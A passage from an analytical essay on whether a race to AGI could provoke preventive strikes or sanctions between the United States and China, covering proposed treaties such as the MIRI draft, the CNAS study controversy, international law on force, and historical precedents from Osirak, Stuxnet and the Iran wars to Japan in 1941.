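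The framework suggests why the state that is ahead may be more dangerous. Before anyone has AGI, a state that is behind would have to attack based on a forecast, against a rival that might already be stronger. A state that has AGI knows more about what AGI can do and may be able to use it in the attack, which could make attacking seem easier and more likely to succeed. If the United States got AGI first, the most likely attack would therefore be an American one on a Chinese project that was about to catch up. Mutual assured AI malfunction relies mainly on the opposite threat, that states that are behind will disable the leader's project.

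A monopoly on AGI would also be hard to preserve by force. The state that held it would have to stop every country that came close to building AGI, perhaps repeatedly. If a Chinese company published an AGI model for anyone to download, the monopoly would end, and strikes on data centres could not restore it. But the prospect of publication might make the leading state more eager to attack while the model was still secret.

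### Speed, secrecy and the period before AGI

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend to do. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962 as a precedent, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster development could be safer if governments could follow one another's progress. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise.

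Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. But Kreps's remedy needs openness as well as speed, and she notes that much of the progress is in proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders cannot easily assess it. If outsiders learn that progress has accelerated but cannot see why, they may become more alarmed without knowing much more about what a rival can do.

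Kreps's case for speed also conflicts with the theory of preventive war, in which a large, rapid shift in power makes bargains fail. Miles Brundage adds that fast competition tempts developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument for openness is stronger. She suggests that states could monitor computing power and energy use and compare published test results, which would reveal a good deal without exposing the models themselves. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage.

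Some uncertainty can restrain an attacker. Patell and Guest say a rival of the United States might doubt three things: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that America is on course to get it, and that America would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If each has a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. With a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, as in the earlier example, a 12.5 percent chance is too low to justify a strike. So a long period of ambiguity could produce more misunderstandings and still give each government a reason to wait.

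### Removing the motive for attack

Mueller describes three approaches to averting attacks on AI projects. The first, protect and pre-empt, mainly means hardening, hiding and duplicating facilities so that attacks are likely to fail, though it can also include disabling the rival's weapons first. The defending state bears most of the expense in advance, and an enemy can look for whatever is left unprotected. This approach struggles to deter attacks that risk little for the attacker. A state may try a cyberattack with little chance of success if it would lose almost nothing by failing.

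Under the second approach, threaten and respond, a state threatens to punish any attacker. This can cost less than protecting every site, but it works only if the attacker expects the victim to identify it and carry out the threat. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI industry may not deter a state that is losing the race, which Mueller compares to a chess player who would happily give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

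The third approach is to reassure and reward a rival so that it prefers peace to attacking. A state could share technology, make its programme more transparent, or even leave its data centres vulnerable to show that it does not seek domination. The approaches can conflict. A state cannot protect its data centres well while also leaving them vulnerable to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack.

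AGI Rideout, a strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, is meant to avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first. It relies mostly on protection. A more resilient AI industry would give China less to gain from attacking it, and better defences against AI-enabled weapons would give the United States less reason to attack China if China pulled ahead. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

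Spare capacity and tighter security would cost money and could slow American AI development. Private companies own most of the facilities, and Mueller expects them to resist these measures unless they see the need for them. Data centres able to survive sabotage would also be harder for other governments to shut down if a developer were about to lose control of its AI. AGI Rideout therefore does more to address the fear of domination than the fear of losing control of AI.

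Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and strengthen their societies against AI-related terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, a state can respond to each new danger as it appears and need not stake everything on one decision to attack.

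If Mazarr were wrong about gradual progress, a government that kept the promise would have to watch a rival finish a dangerous system, and one that expected to break it would reassure nobody. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single profound threshold could change how both sides behave, though he thinks resilience would soften the shock. Continued investment is a second problem, because Washington might see it as insurance against falling behind while Beijing sees it as an attempt to get ahead. Mueller warns that foreign audiences usually trust actions over words when the two conflict.

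Patell and Guest explain why American promises of restraint might not convince anyone. An aggressive government could make the same promises, wait until AI had made it dominant, and then break them. A sincere government might change its mind or lose an election. They therefore consider measures that would make breaking the promises impossible or harmful to the United States, such as limits built into AI hardware. The United States would give up some of the power that an AI lead might bring, but they think this could be worthwhile if it avoided a preventive war. They note that American leaders sometimes designed their Cold War nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced their ability to win. The promises might not have to be permanent, since a rival that expected to catch up would need reassurance only until then.

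### What to tell leaders

If belief in decisive stakes makes attacks more likely, then warning leaders about AGI is itself risky. Clark asks whether it is better to inform policymakers fully about how powerful AI could become or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that the technology brings stability. Clark is not fully convinced by the case for informing them, though most people would choose to do so. The problem is especially awkward for supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction. Hendrycks and Khoja expect officials to consider harsh measures more readily once they understand the danger, but that understanding may also lead them to attack.

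Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Such leaders would have little reason to spend money on resilience or negotiate limits. If they changed their minds only when a rival was months from building it, it would be too late for most of the slower remedies.

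Leaders can, however, take the danger seriously without believing that whoever comes first will rule the world. They could learn that nuclear deterrence will probably survive, that the American lead is short, and that a loss of control would threaten the country that built the system as well as everyone else. This would weaken the case for attacking out of fear of domination, but there would still be a case for attacking a project that seemed about to escape its builders' control. A government might also use that danger as a pretext for stopping a competitor.

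Mueller advises a leading country whose rival feels insecure not to oversell what AGI will do for its military power. But he thinks the US government has relatively little say in how AGI is portrayed. Companies and individuals trying to attract investment have strong incentives to make the technology sound as powerful as possible, and foreign governments hear them too.

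## What treaty drafts and policy plans prescribe for violators

A leader who believed the strongest claims about AI could choose from several published plans for stopping a rival. The bluntest is from March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

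Yudkowsky expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so on his assumptions it was the smaller disaster. He proposed no sanctions or procedure for settling disputes, and the only evidence he mentioned was possible intelligence reports. He later explained that he meant force used by states to uphold an agreement, not violence by individuals.

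### A coordinated halt or a threat of sabotage

Two years later Barnett and Scher, also of MIRI, compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They prefer the one that begins with an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI work, and leads to an internationally coordinated halt. Another, which they call "threat of sabotage", closely resembles mutual assured AI malfunction. The other two are an American national project and light regulation of private companies.

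Barnett and Scher find a threat of sabotage somewhat attractive because it could slow AI down without requiring much trust. But they doubt it would be stable, and they worry about escalation.

A halt needs some coercion too, since a state may refuse to join or may cheat.

### The enforcement articles of the MIRI draft

Barnett and Scher worked out the details with two colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also forbids anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek had finished training R1 by January 2025 using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the threshold for the ban.

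The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission aims to build a superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that intent. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the coalition's technical body can change the limits immediately for 30 days, unless the United States or China vetoes the change.

A rough calculation shows why the draft focuses on finding chips. At half their rated speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, while a data centre with 100,000 would need less than six hours. A state suspected of a violation has five days to answer a complaint, long enough for a data centre of that size to pass the limit many times over. Other governments would have more than six hours to respond, because passing the limit would not in itself produce a superintelligence. However, the drafters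 accept that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

Even before anyone breaks a rule, states that stay outside the agreement lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If a member breaks the agreement, the coalition's Executive Council can demand closer monitoring, make the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes.

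A state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and use that year to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. The drafters say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. A government that had decided to build a superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips, so other states might treat notice of withdrawal as a reason to prepare a strike.

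The draft requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. The attacker may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government, and must end it once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped.

However, any member with credible evidence can take Protective Actions without permission, and the Executive Council reviews them afterwards. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, a finding that it had broken the agreement, or a condemnation of its own strike. If either cheated, the council could not call for sanctions without the cheater's consent, and the other country would have to decide alone whether to impose sanctions or attack.

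Most arms control treaties leave the threat of force unstated. The MIRI draft and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium, both take some of their principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither existing treaty gives its members a right to bomb a violator. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members recommend sanctions and refer grave cases to the United Nations. The MIRI drafters wrote force into their text because they think an explicit threat deters better and written conditions would make force harder for states to abuse.

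### The CNAS study and its critics

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, makes a much more modest claim about the stakes. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The study supposes, without predicting, that AGI exists or is imminent, and describes five ways this could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Stokes looks for limits on each and denies that AGI would automatically make either country dominant. He also finds that China's AI community is not oriented toward AGI the way Silicon Valley is, and that it might never be.

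The study makes nine recommendations, none of which mentions a military strike. They include keeping American technology and resources from helping Chinese AI, and putting AGI on the agenda for talks with Beijing. Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. The recommendation behind the later uproar is for an exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project.

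The Chinese news site Guancha reports in *"Extremely Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centres* (2026) that Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options in the study. The military ones include strikes on data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, and preventive strikes before China has developed it. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the study's observations that conventional bombs can destroy data centres and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

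Stokes asks officials to consider strikes but does not recommend carrying them out. An exercise might even persuade the participants that bombing China would be a terrible idea. Wilkins's headline is therefore fair, while Guancha's overstates the case.

Still, officials running the exercise would probably have to assume higher stakes than Stokes defends in the rest of the study before a strike looked sensible. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate formal theory, a strike beat sabotage only when the stake was more than four times what the attacker would lose by striking, even with no risk of nuclear war. The stake may well be smaller than that if AGI brings an uncertain advantage that a country must work to turn into power. The study does allow for worse outcomes, including loss of control, and a government can reasonably plan for things it thinks unlikely.

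William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them in the future. His objection applies to preventive strikes in general as well as to strikes on data centres. The same buildings can train an AGI or run ordinary online services, and an attacker would have to guess which they would do.

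Stokes had already conceded that such measures could draw the two countries into full-scale war, according to *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing Chinese AI Data Centres" as an Option* (2026), by the Taiwanese outlet i-Media. His only answer to Hartung's worry about evidence is that agencies should decide beforehand what they would need to know.

Chinese commentators were angrier. Guancha noted that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that openly discussing such attacks damages relations and that technological competition is no reason for war. In *AI Expert: Wild Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centres Shows the US Is Anxious* (2026), from the broadcaster Kankan News, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute saw the proposal as a sign that the US is worried about falling behind.

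Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, argued in *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centres, China Should Hit Back at Its Homeland* (2026) that China should treat a strike on one of its data centres as a declaration of war. He wrote that China should respond by attacking American bases and data centres in Asia and the Pacific, as well as targets in the United States, for which he suggested intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he hoped to deter a war, and that Washington might risk an attack if it expected China not to hit back.

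Hu was a retired journalist when he wrote this, so his commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. But the response he describes would create the danger Delaney pointed out, and American officers would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether an approaching missile was nuclear.

### What international law allows

Economic measures need the least legal justification. A government may generally refuse to sell chips to another country, deny visas to its officials or stop buying its goods, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Most trade agreements also have national security exceptions, which governments tend to interpret broadly.

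Sanctions that would otherwise break a legal obligation, such as suspending a trade agreement, can be lawful as countermeasures if they respond to an earlier illegal act by the target. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in 2001. Countermeasures must be proportionate, aim to make the target meet its obligations, and not involve force. They should be reversible where possible. Except in urgent cases, the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

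An AI treaty would therefore widen the range of lawful sanctions against its members. Without a treaty, a state that trains a superintelligence on its own territory breaks no specific international rule, and neither does a state that never joined one, so other states would find it hard to justify countermeasures. Many governments regard cyber sabotage that physically destroys equipment as a use of force, but they disagree about sabotage that only corrupts data.

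Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many states accept that they may also use force against an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces destroyed the American steamer Caroline, which was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state argued that the need for self-defence had to be instant and overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no time for deliberation.

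Preventive force has much less support. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States claimed a wider right in its 2002 National Security Strategy, arguing that the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt to modern weapons. In 2004 a panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN secretary-general rejected unilateral preventive force and advised states with good evidence of a more distant danger to take it to the Security Council.

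The MIRI draft's appeal to self-defence is hard to justify under existing law. Training an AI in a data centre is not an armed attack, and if the builders later lost control of the AI, it is unclear whether that would count as an attack by any state. Lawyers dispute whether even states that join the treaty, and so promise not to retaliate, can consent years in advance to being bombed. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations override those in other treaties.

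Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force, which makes open deterrence legally problematic. A government that announces it will bomb any rival close to superintelligence is threatening an act that most lawyers would consider illegal.

The Security Council could remove these doubts, since it can order sanctions under Article 41 and authorise force under Article 42. But such decisions need nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from its permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A member involved in a dispute must abstain when the council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. China or the United States could therefore veto any measure against its own projects or an ally's. If the council is deadlocked, the General Assembly can recommend action but not require it.

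An appeal to the Security Council, which the MIRI draft lists among the steps before force, would therefore achieve little against the countries most likely to build a superintelligence. Other governments could still restrict trade with those countries without the Council's approval, and persuade more governments to join them. Economic pressure is thus the only strong tool with a secure legal basis against a permanent member. A government that no longer expected it to work would have no authorised way to go further, and would have to rely on a contested claim of self-defence or act secretly.

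### Whether higher stakes bring harsher measures

| Plan | Assumed stakes | Trigger | Economic steps | Force | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal | Extinction | A large chip cluster outside the agreement | Tracking of chip sales, but no sanctions | Yes, even at some risk of nuclear war | Governments in the agreement |
| Threat of sabotage, as described by Barnett and Scher | Domination or extinction | A project that rivals judge too dangerous | Not central | Possible if sabotage escalates | Each government alone |
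| MIRI draft | Extinction | A breach of the limits on chips, training or research | No chips for outsiders; sanctions before force except in emergencies | Yes, as a last resort | Any member, with later review |
| CNAS study | An uncertain shift in power | China approaching AGI, with the exact point left to an exercise | Limits on American help for Chinese AI | An option to examine | The United States |

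The plans give limited support to the claim that higher stakes lead to harsher measures. Those that assume extinction is possible all leave open the use of force, while Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel, which could work only if the stakes were moderate, goes no further than exclusion. But the first three plans in the table come from people at one institute who share a view of the danger, so they are hardly independent evidence. And Stokes considers strikes even though he regards the advantage at stake as uncertain.

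We also can't predict much about how soon a plan resorts to force from the stakes it assumes. Yudkowsky and the MIRI drafters fear the same catastrophe, but he went straight to proposing airstrikes, while their draft normally requires sanctions first and drops that requirement when time is short. Brundage's proposal likewise reserves military threats for extreme cases. Under both the MIRI draft and Brundage's proposal, a government that discovered a dangerous project early could try a good deal of economic pressure before using force.

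These plans show what their drafters want, and governments may do something else. The MIRI drafters say the political will for their agreement does not exist. They expect leaders who understood the danger to accept limited military action, but writing a right to use force into a draft does not test that forecast. The drafters will never have to order a strike or answer for the consequences. Officials might have to, and as Hu observes, they avoid discussing such a showdown in public. A government could plan for one in secret while its published strategy mentioned only export controls.

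## The historical record of sanctions, sabotage and strikes

Since the 1940s, governments have bombed a few of their rivals' nuclear programmes and seriously considered bombing many more. Their leaders have explained at length why they gave up on milder measures, though often to justify a decision they had already made.

### Who attacks nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In its statistical tests, three factors made such cases more likely: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country with the programme, and clashing foreign policies. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

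Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. If this is a logistic coefficient, past violent conflict would multiply the odds of an attack or a serious plan for one by about 17. The 95 percent range would be from a little over 2 to about 120, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In 2020, other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same coefficient.

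The study counts a strike and a serious plan to strike as the same outcome, which weakens its apparent support for the claim that high stakes lead frightened governments to use force whatever the consequences. Suppose that ten programmes belong to states that could retaliate heavily and ten to states that could not. Governments consider attacking five in each group, then bomb four in the weak states and none in the strong ones. In a model that combines plans and strikes, each group has five cases and retaliation appears to make no difference, even though the fear of it may have prevented every attack on a strong state.

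Fuhrmann's own case histories in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* suggest that something like this happened. According to Fuhrmann, the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military costs were too high, and India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because it feared international condemnation.

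The data are also limited to targets without nuclear weapons, so they include nothing like a Chinese attack on an American AI project. Many of the attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear research, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. A country already at war has less to fear from one more raid. Fuhrmann describes only two raids as coming out of the blue, Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Some states may also never have started a programme because they expected an attack, as Debs and Monteiro's model predicts, and the data would not include them.

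Timing seems to matter as well as fear. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear programmes across many countries and linked the risk of armed conflict to how close a state was to getting the bomb. Across 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, peacetime raids caused modest delays, while wartime raids achieved less because they often missed or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful raids, however, came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

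### Whether sanctions lead to armed disputes

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, studied sanctions imposed between 1948 and 1998. They found that the use of military force became significantly more likely after a state imposed sanctions, and that democracies were especially likely to end up in an armed dispute with their target. They argue that democratic leaders design sanctions to hurt their own voters as little as possible, which the target takes as a sign of weak resolve, but that these leaders have committed themselves publicly and would look weak if they backed down.

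This does not show that sanctions cause fighting. Governments impose sanctions on states with which they already have serious quarrels, and those quarrels may turn violent with or without sanctions. Governments also often impose sanctions in response to fighting. Researchers in this field count threats and shows of force as "militarised disputes", so a dispute can escalate in the data even if no one uses force.

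Lektzian and Sprecher also left out threats of sanctions that worked. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, criticises this because targets that care little about the issue will give in to a threat and never face sanctions. He cites figures showing that American threats between 1975 and 1994 got results in 56 percent of trade disputes and 92 percent of environmental ones. Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes and 60 targets give in. It imposes sanctions on the other 40, and four of those disputes turn violent. A study of imposed sanctions alone will report violence in 10 percent of cases, although only 4 percent of all the disputes turned violent.

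Venteicher included threats in his own tests and found that disputes were more likely to escalate when the sanctioning state cared more about the issue. That fits the claim about stakes, but he treated the decision to impose sanctions as a sign of how much a state cared, so his analysis of the later step from sanctions to fighting has the same problem of cause and effect. His theory worked poorly for the 1970s and 1980s and much better after the Cold War. An earlier study he discusses found a weak tendency for sanctions to make armed conflict less likely, but that result could easily have been chance.

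Peterson and Drury (2011), in *Sanctioning violence*, found that in data from 1914 to 2000, states under sanctions were more likely to face armed disputes with countries that had taken no part in the sanctions. They suggest that sanctions make violence against the target more acceptable to others. Another possible explanation is that states under sanctions tend to have many enemies.

Sanctions are therefore a weak warning sign that force may follow. Governments threatened or imposed sanctions more than 1,400 times between 1945 and 2005, and most of those disputes did not lead to war.

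### Iran: sanctions, Stuxnet and the 2015 deal

Iran's opponents have used measures ranging from sanctions to open war over the past two decades. In 2002 an exile group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over the programme from the mid-2000s, and in 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. Meanwhile, its stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, grew from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013.

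The United States and Israel turned to sabotage without waiting to see whether sanctions would work. They began developing the Stuxnet computer worm at about the time of the first UN sanctions on Iran. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that President George W. Bush had wanted an alternative to accepting an Iranian bomb or going to war. According to Sanger, President Obama told aides that if the cyber campaign failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, because Israel might bomb Iran first. Obama was therefore using sabotage to give sanctions time to work and to keep Israel from using force.

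Stuxnet broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. American officials thought the whole cyber campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Some outside experts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Israel also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists during these years.

In 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, give up nearly all its enriched uranium and accept intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but so did the United States' decision to stop insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether.

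Obama defended the agreement by telling Americans the alternative was "some form of war". He said bombing would set Iran back a few years at best and would probably drive the programme further underground and end inspections. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, thought the deal only postponed the danger, because its main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years.

### Iran: renewed sanctions and war

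President Trump agreed with Netanyahu. When he left the deal in 2018, inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits, but Trump said the agreement had a "decaying and rotten structure" that could not prevent an Iranian bomb. His new sanctions cut Iran's oil exports even more than the earlier ones.

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent usually used in weapons. The harshest economic pressure so far coincided with Iran's fastest nuclear progress, and the sabotage seems to have made Iran more defiant. But Iran had not built a bomb. American intelligence agencies believed that it had stopped designing one in 2003, and as late as March 2025 they believed it had not resumed. Iran's leaders may have held back partly because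 they feared an attack.

In spring 2025 Trump gave Iran two months to make a new nuclear deal. Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the deadline passed and two days before the next planned round of talks. Netanyahu said Iran threatened Israel's survival and could have a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps a few months. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Trump dismissed his intelligence agencies' view that Iran was not building a bomb.

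The fighting lasted twelve days and killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Trump said the bombing had obliterated the sites, but a leaked early American assessment estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Neither estimate could account for the enriched uranium, which Iran may have moved or stored in tunnels that survived.

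Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, and the UN restored its sanctions that September. The Iranian currency collapsed in December. On 28 February 2026, two days after another round of negotiations, the United States and Israel launched a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader. American officials gave several reasons for the war, including Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and regime change. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to attack anyway and that Iran would have retaliated against American bases. Trump said he believed Iran would strike first. By April he said he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was underground. It is hard to know from such inconsistent explanations how much the fear of a bomb contributed to the decision.

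Estimates by American officials of how quickly Iran could make enough uranium for one bomb are a rough way to compare the effects of these measures:

| Date | What had happened | Time needed for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | UN sanctions, oil embargo and Stuxnet | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016 | The 2015 deal came into force | About 12 months |
| July 2024 | Renewed American sanctions and more sabotage | 1 to 2 weeks |
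| November 2026 | Two bombing campaigns | Unknown |

The deal did the most to lengthen this time, though sanctions had helped to produce the deal. The figures leave out the further time needed to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. The strikes may have delayed Iran more than the deal did, but nobody can check, and Obama's warning about inspections has proved right. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the 2025 war began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the size or location of this stockpile. The agency also does not know exactly where an underground enrichment site at Isfahan is or whether it holds nuclear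 material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

The second war has also been far more expensive than the first. Iran blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption ever to the world's oil supply. By November 2026 the war had cost the United States about $48 billion in military spending. The United States kept using economic pressure alongside force. It imposed a naval blockade in April and was still leading a campaign to isolate Iran's economy in December.

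### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 without first making a long attempt at sanctions. It had asked France not to supply the reactor, and Israeli agents probably blew up parts for it in a French warehouse in 1979. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the raid that Iraqi bombs would have brought "another Holocaust". *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation* (Malin, 2009) quotes his explanation of the timing: "now, not later, because later may be too late". Israel wanted to strike before Iraq loaded the reactor with fuel, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

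The raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor, but it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. The Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri recalled that his colleagues had only been "dabbling" before the attack, and that money poured into the programme for the next ten years. Others reply that Iraq would eventually have used the reactor for weapons. Iraq's new programme was secret, and the United States did not know about some of the sites when it bombed Iraq in 1991.

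Twelve years of sanctions and intermittent inspections followed. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that these had failed and that waiting was too dangerous after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its National Security Strategy stated: "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". This reasoning is very close to the argument that high stakes in AI justify acting on uncertain evidence.

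UN inspectors returned to Iraq and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Sanctions and inspections had worked much better than American leaders believed, and Bush and his advisers went to war because they mistakenly thought these milder tools had failed.

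### North Korea and China, where the United States held back

In May 1994 North Korea began removing fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration prepared a plan to bomb the site. William Perry, the secretary of defence, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". Commanders expected a war to cause more than half a million American and South Korean military casualties in its first three months. North Korea had no proven nuclear weapon, but it had thousands of artillery pieces, many of them within range of Seoul.

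Even sanctions looked dangerous, because North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. The Clinton administration was pursuing UN sanctions and discussing troop reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang for talks that led to a deal. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The agreement probably delayed the programme longer than most bombing raids have delayed other countries' programmes.

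Thirty years earlier, the United States had considered attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials' options included sabotage by agents from Taiwan and strikes with small nuclear weapons. The United States already had an almost complete trade embargo on China, so it had few sanctions left to try. In 1963, Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet Union about action against the programme, but Moscow was not interested.

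After Kennedy's death, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. China tested one the next month. American intelligence had expected a later test that used plutonium instead of uranium, so raids based on that intelligence might have missed some important targets.

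China became a nuclear power, and the United States has coexisted with it for more than sixty years. The officials who lowered their estimate of the stakes seem to have been right, although nobody could be sure in 1964.

### Japan in 1941

Economic pressure can also provoke the state it is meant to restrain. After Japan moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and soon cut off oil, hoping to discourage further conquests. America had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, and Japanese naval leaders warned that their reserves would last about two years, or less if war broke out. Japan could give up its conquests in China, let its navy run out of fuel, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. In November Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that if Japan waited, it would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years. Japan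 attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, about four months after the oil stopped.

Fearon's commitment problem fits this case closely. The embargo made Japan weaker every month, so its leaders preferred a war they might lose to a peace on terms that would keep getting worse. McCormack and Pascoe's warning about very harsh sanctions also applies. Roosevelt had worried that cutting off oil would drive Japan towards the East Indies, and he may have intended to allow some oil sales, but officials refused to release the money Japan needed to pay for them.

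Chip controls create less urgency than an oil embargo because chips, unlike oil, are not used up. China has not responded to the controls with force. The danger would be greater if China's leaders believed that a decisive AI advantage was a year or two away and that the controls would make them miss it. They might then want to deny the technology to everyone, and could do so by striking the factories in Taiwan that make nearly all the most advanced chips, which are within range of Chinese missiles.

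### Whether stakes or retaliation explains who was attacked

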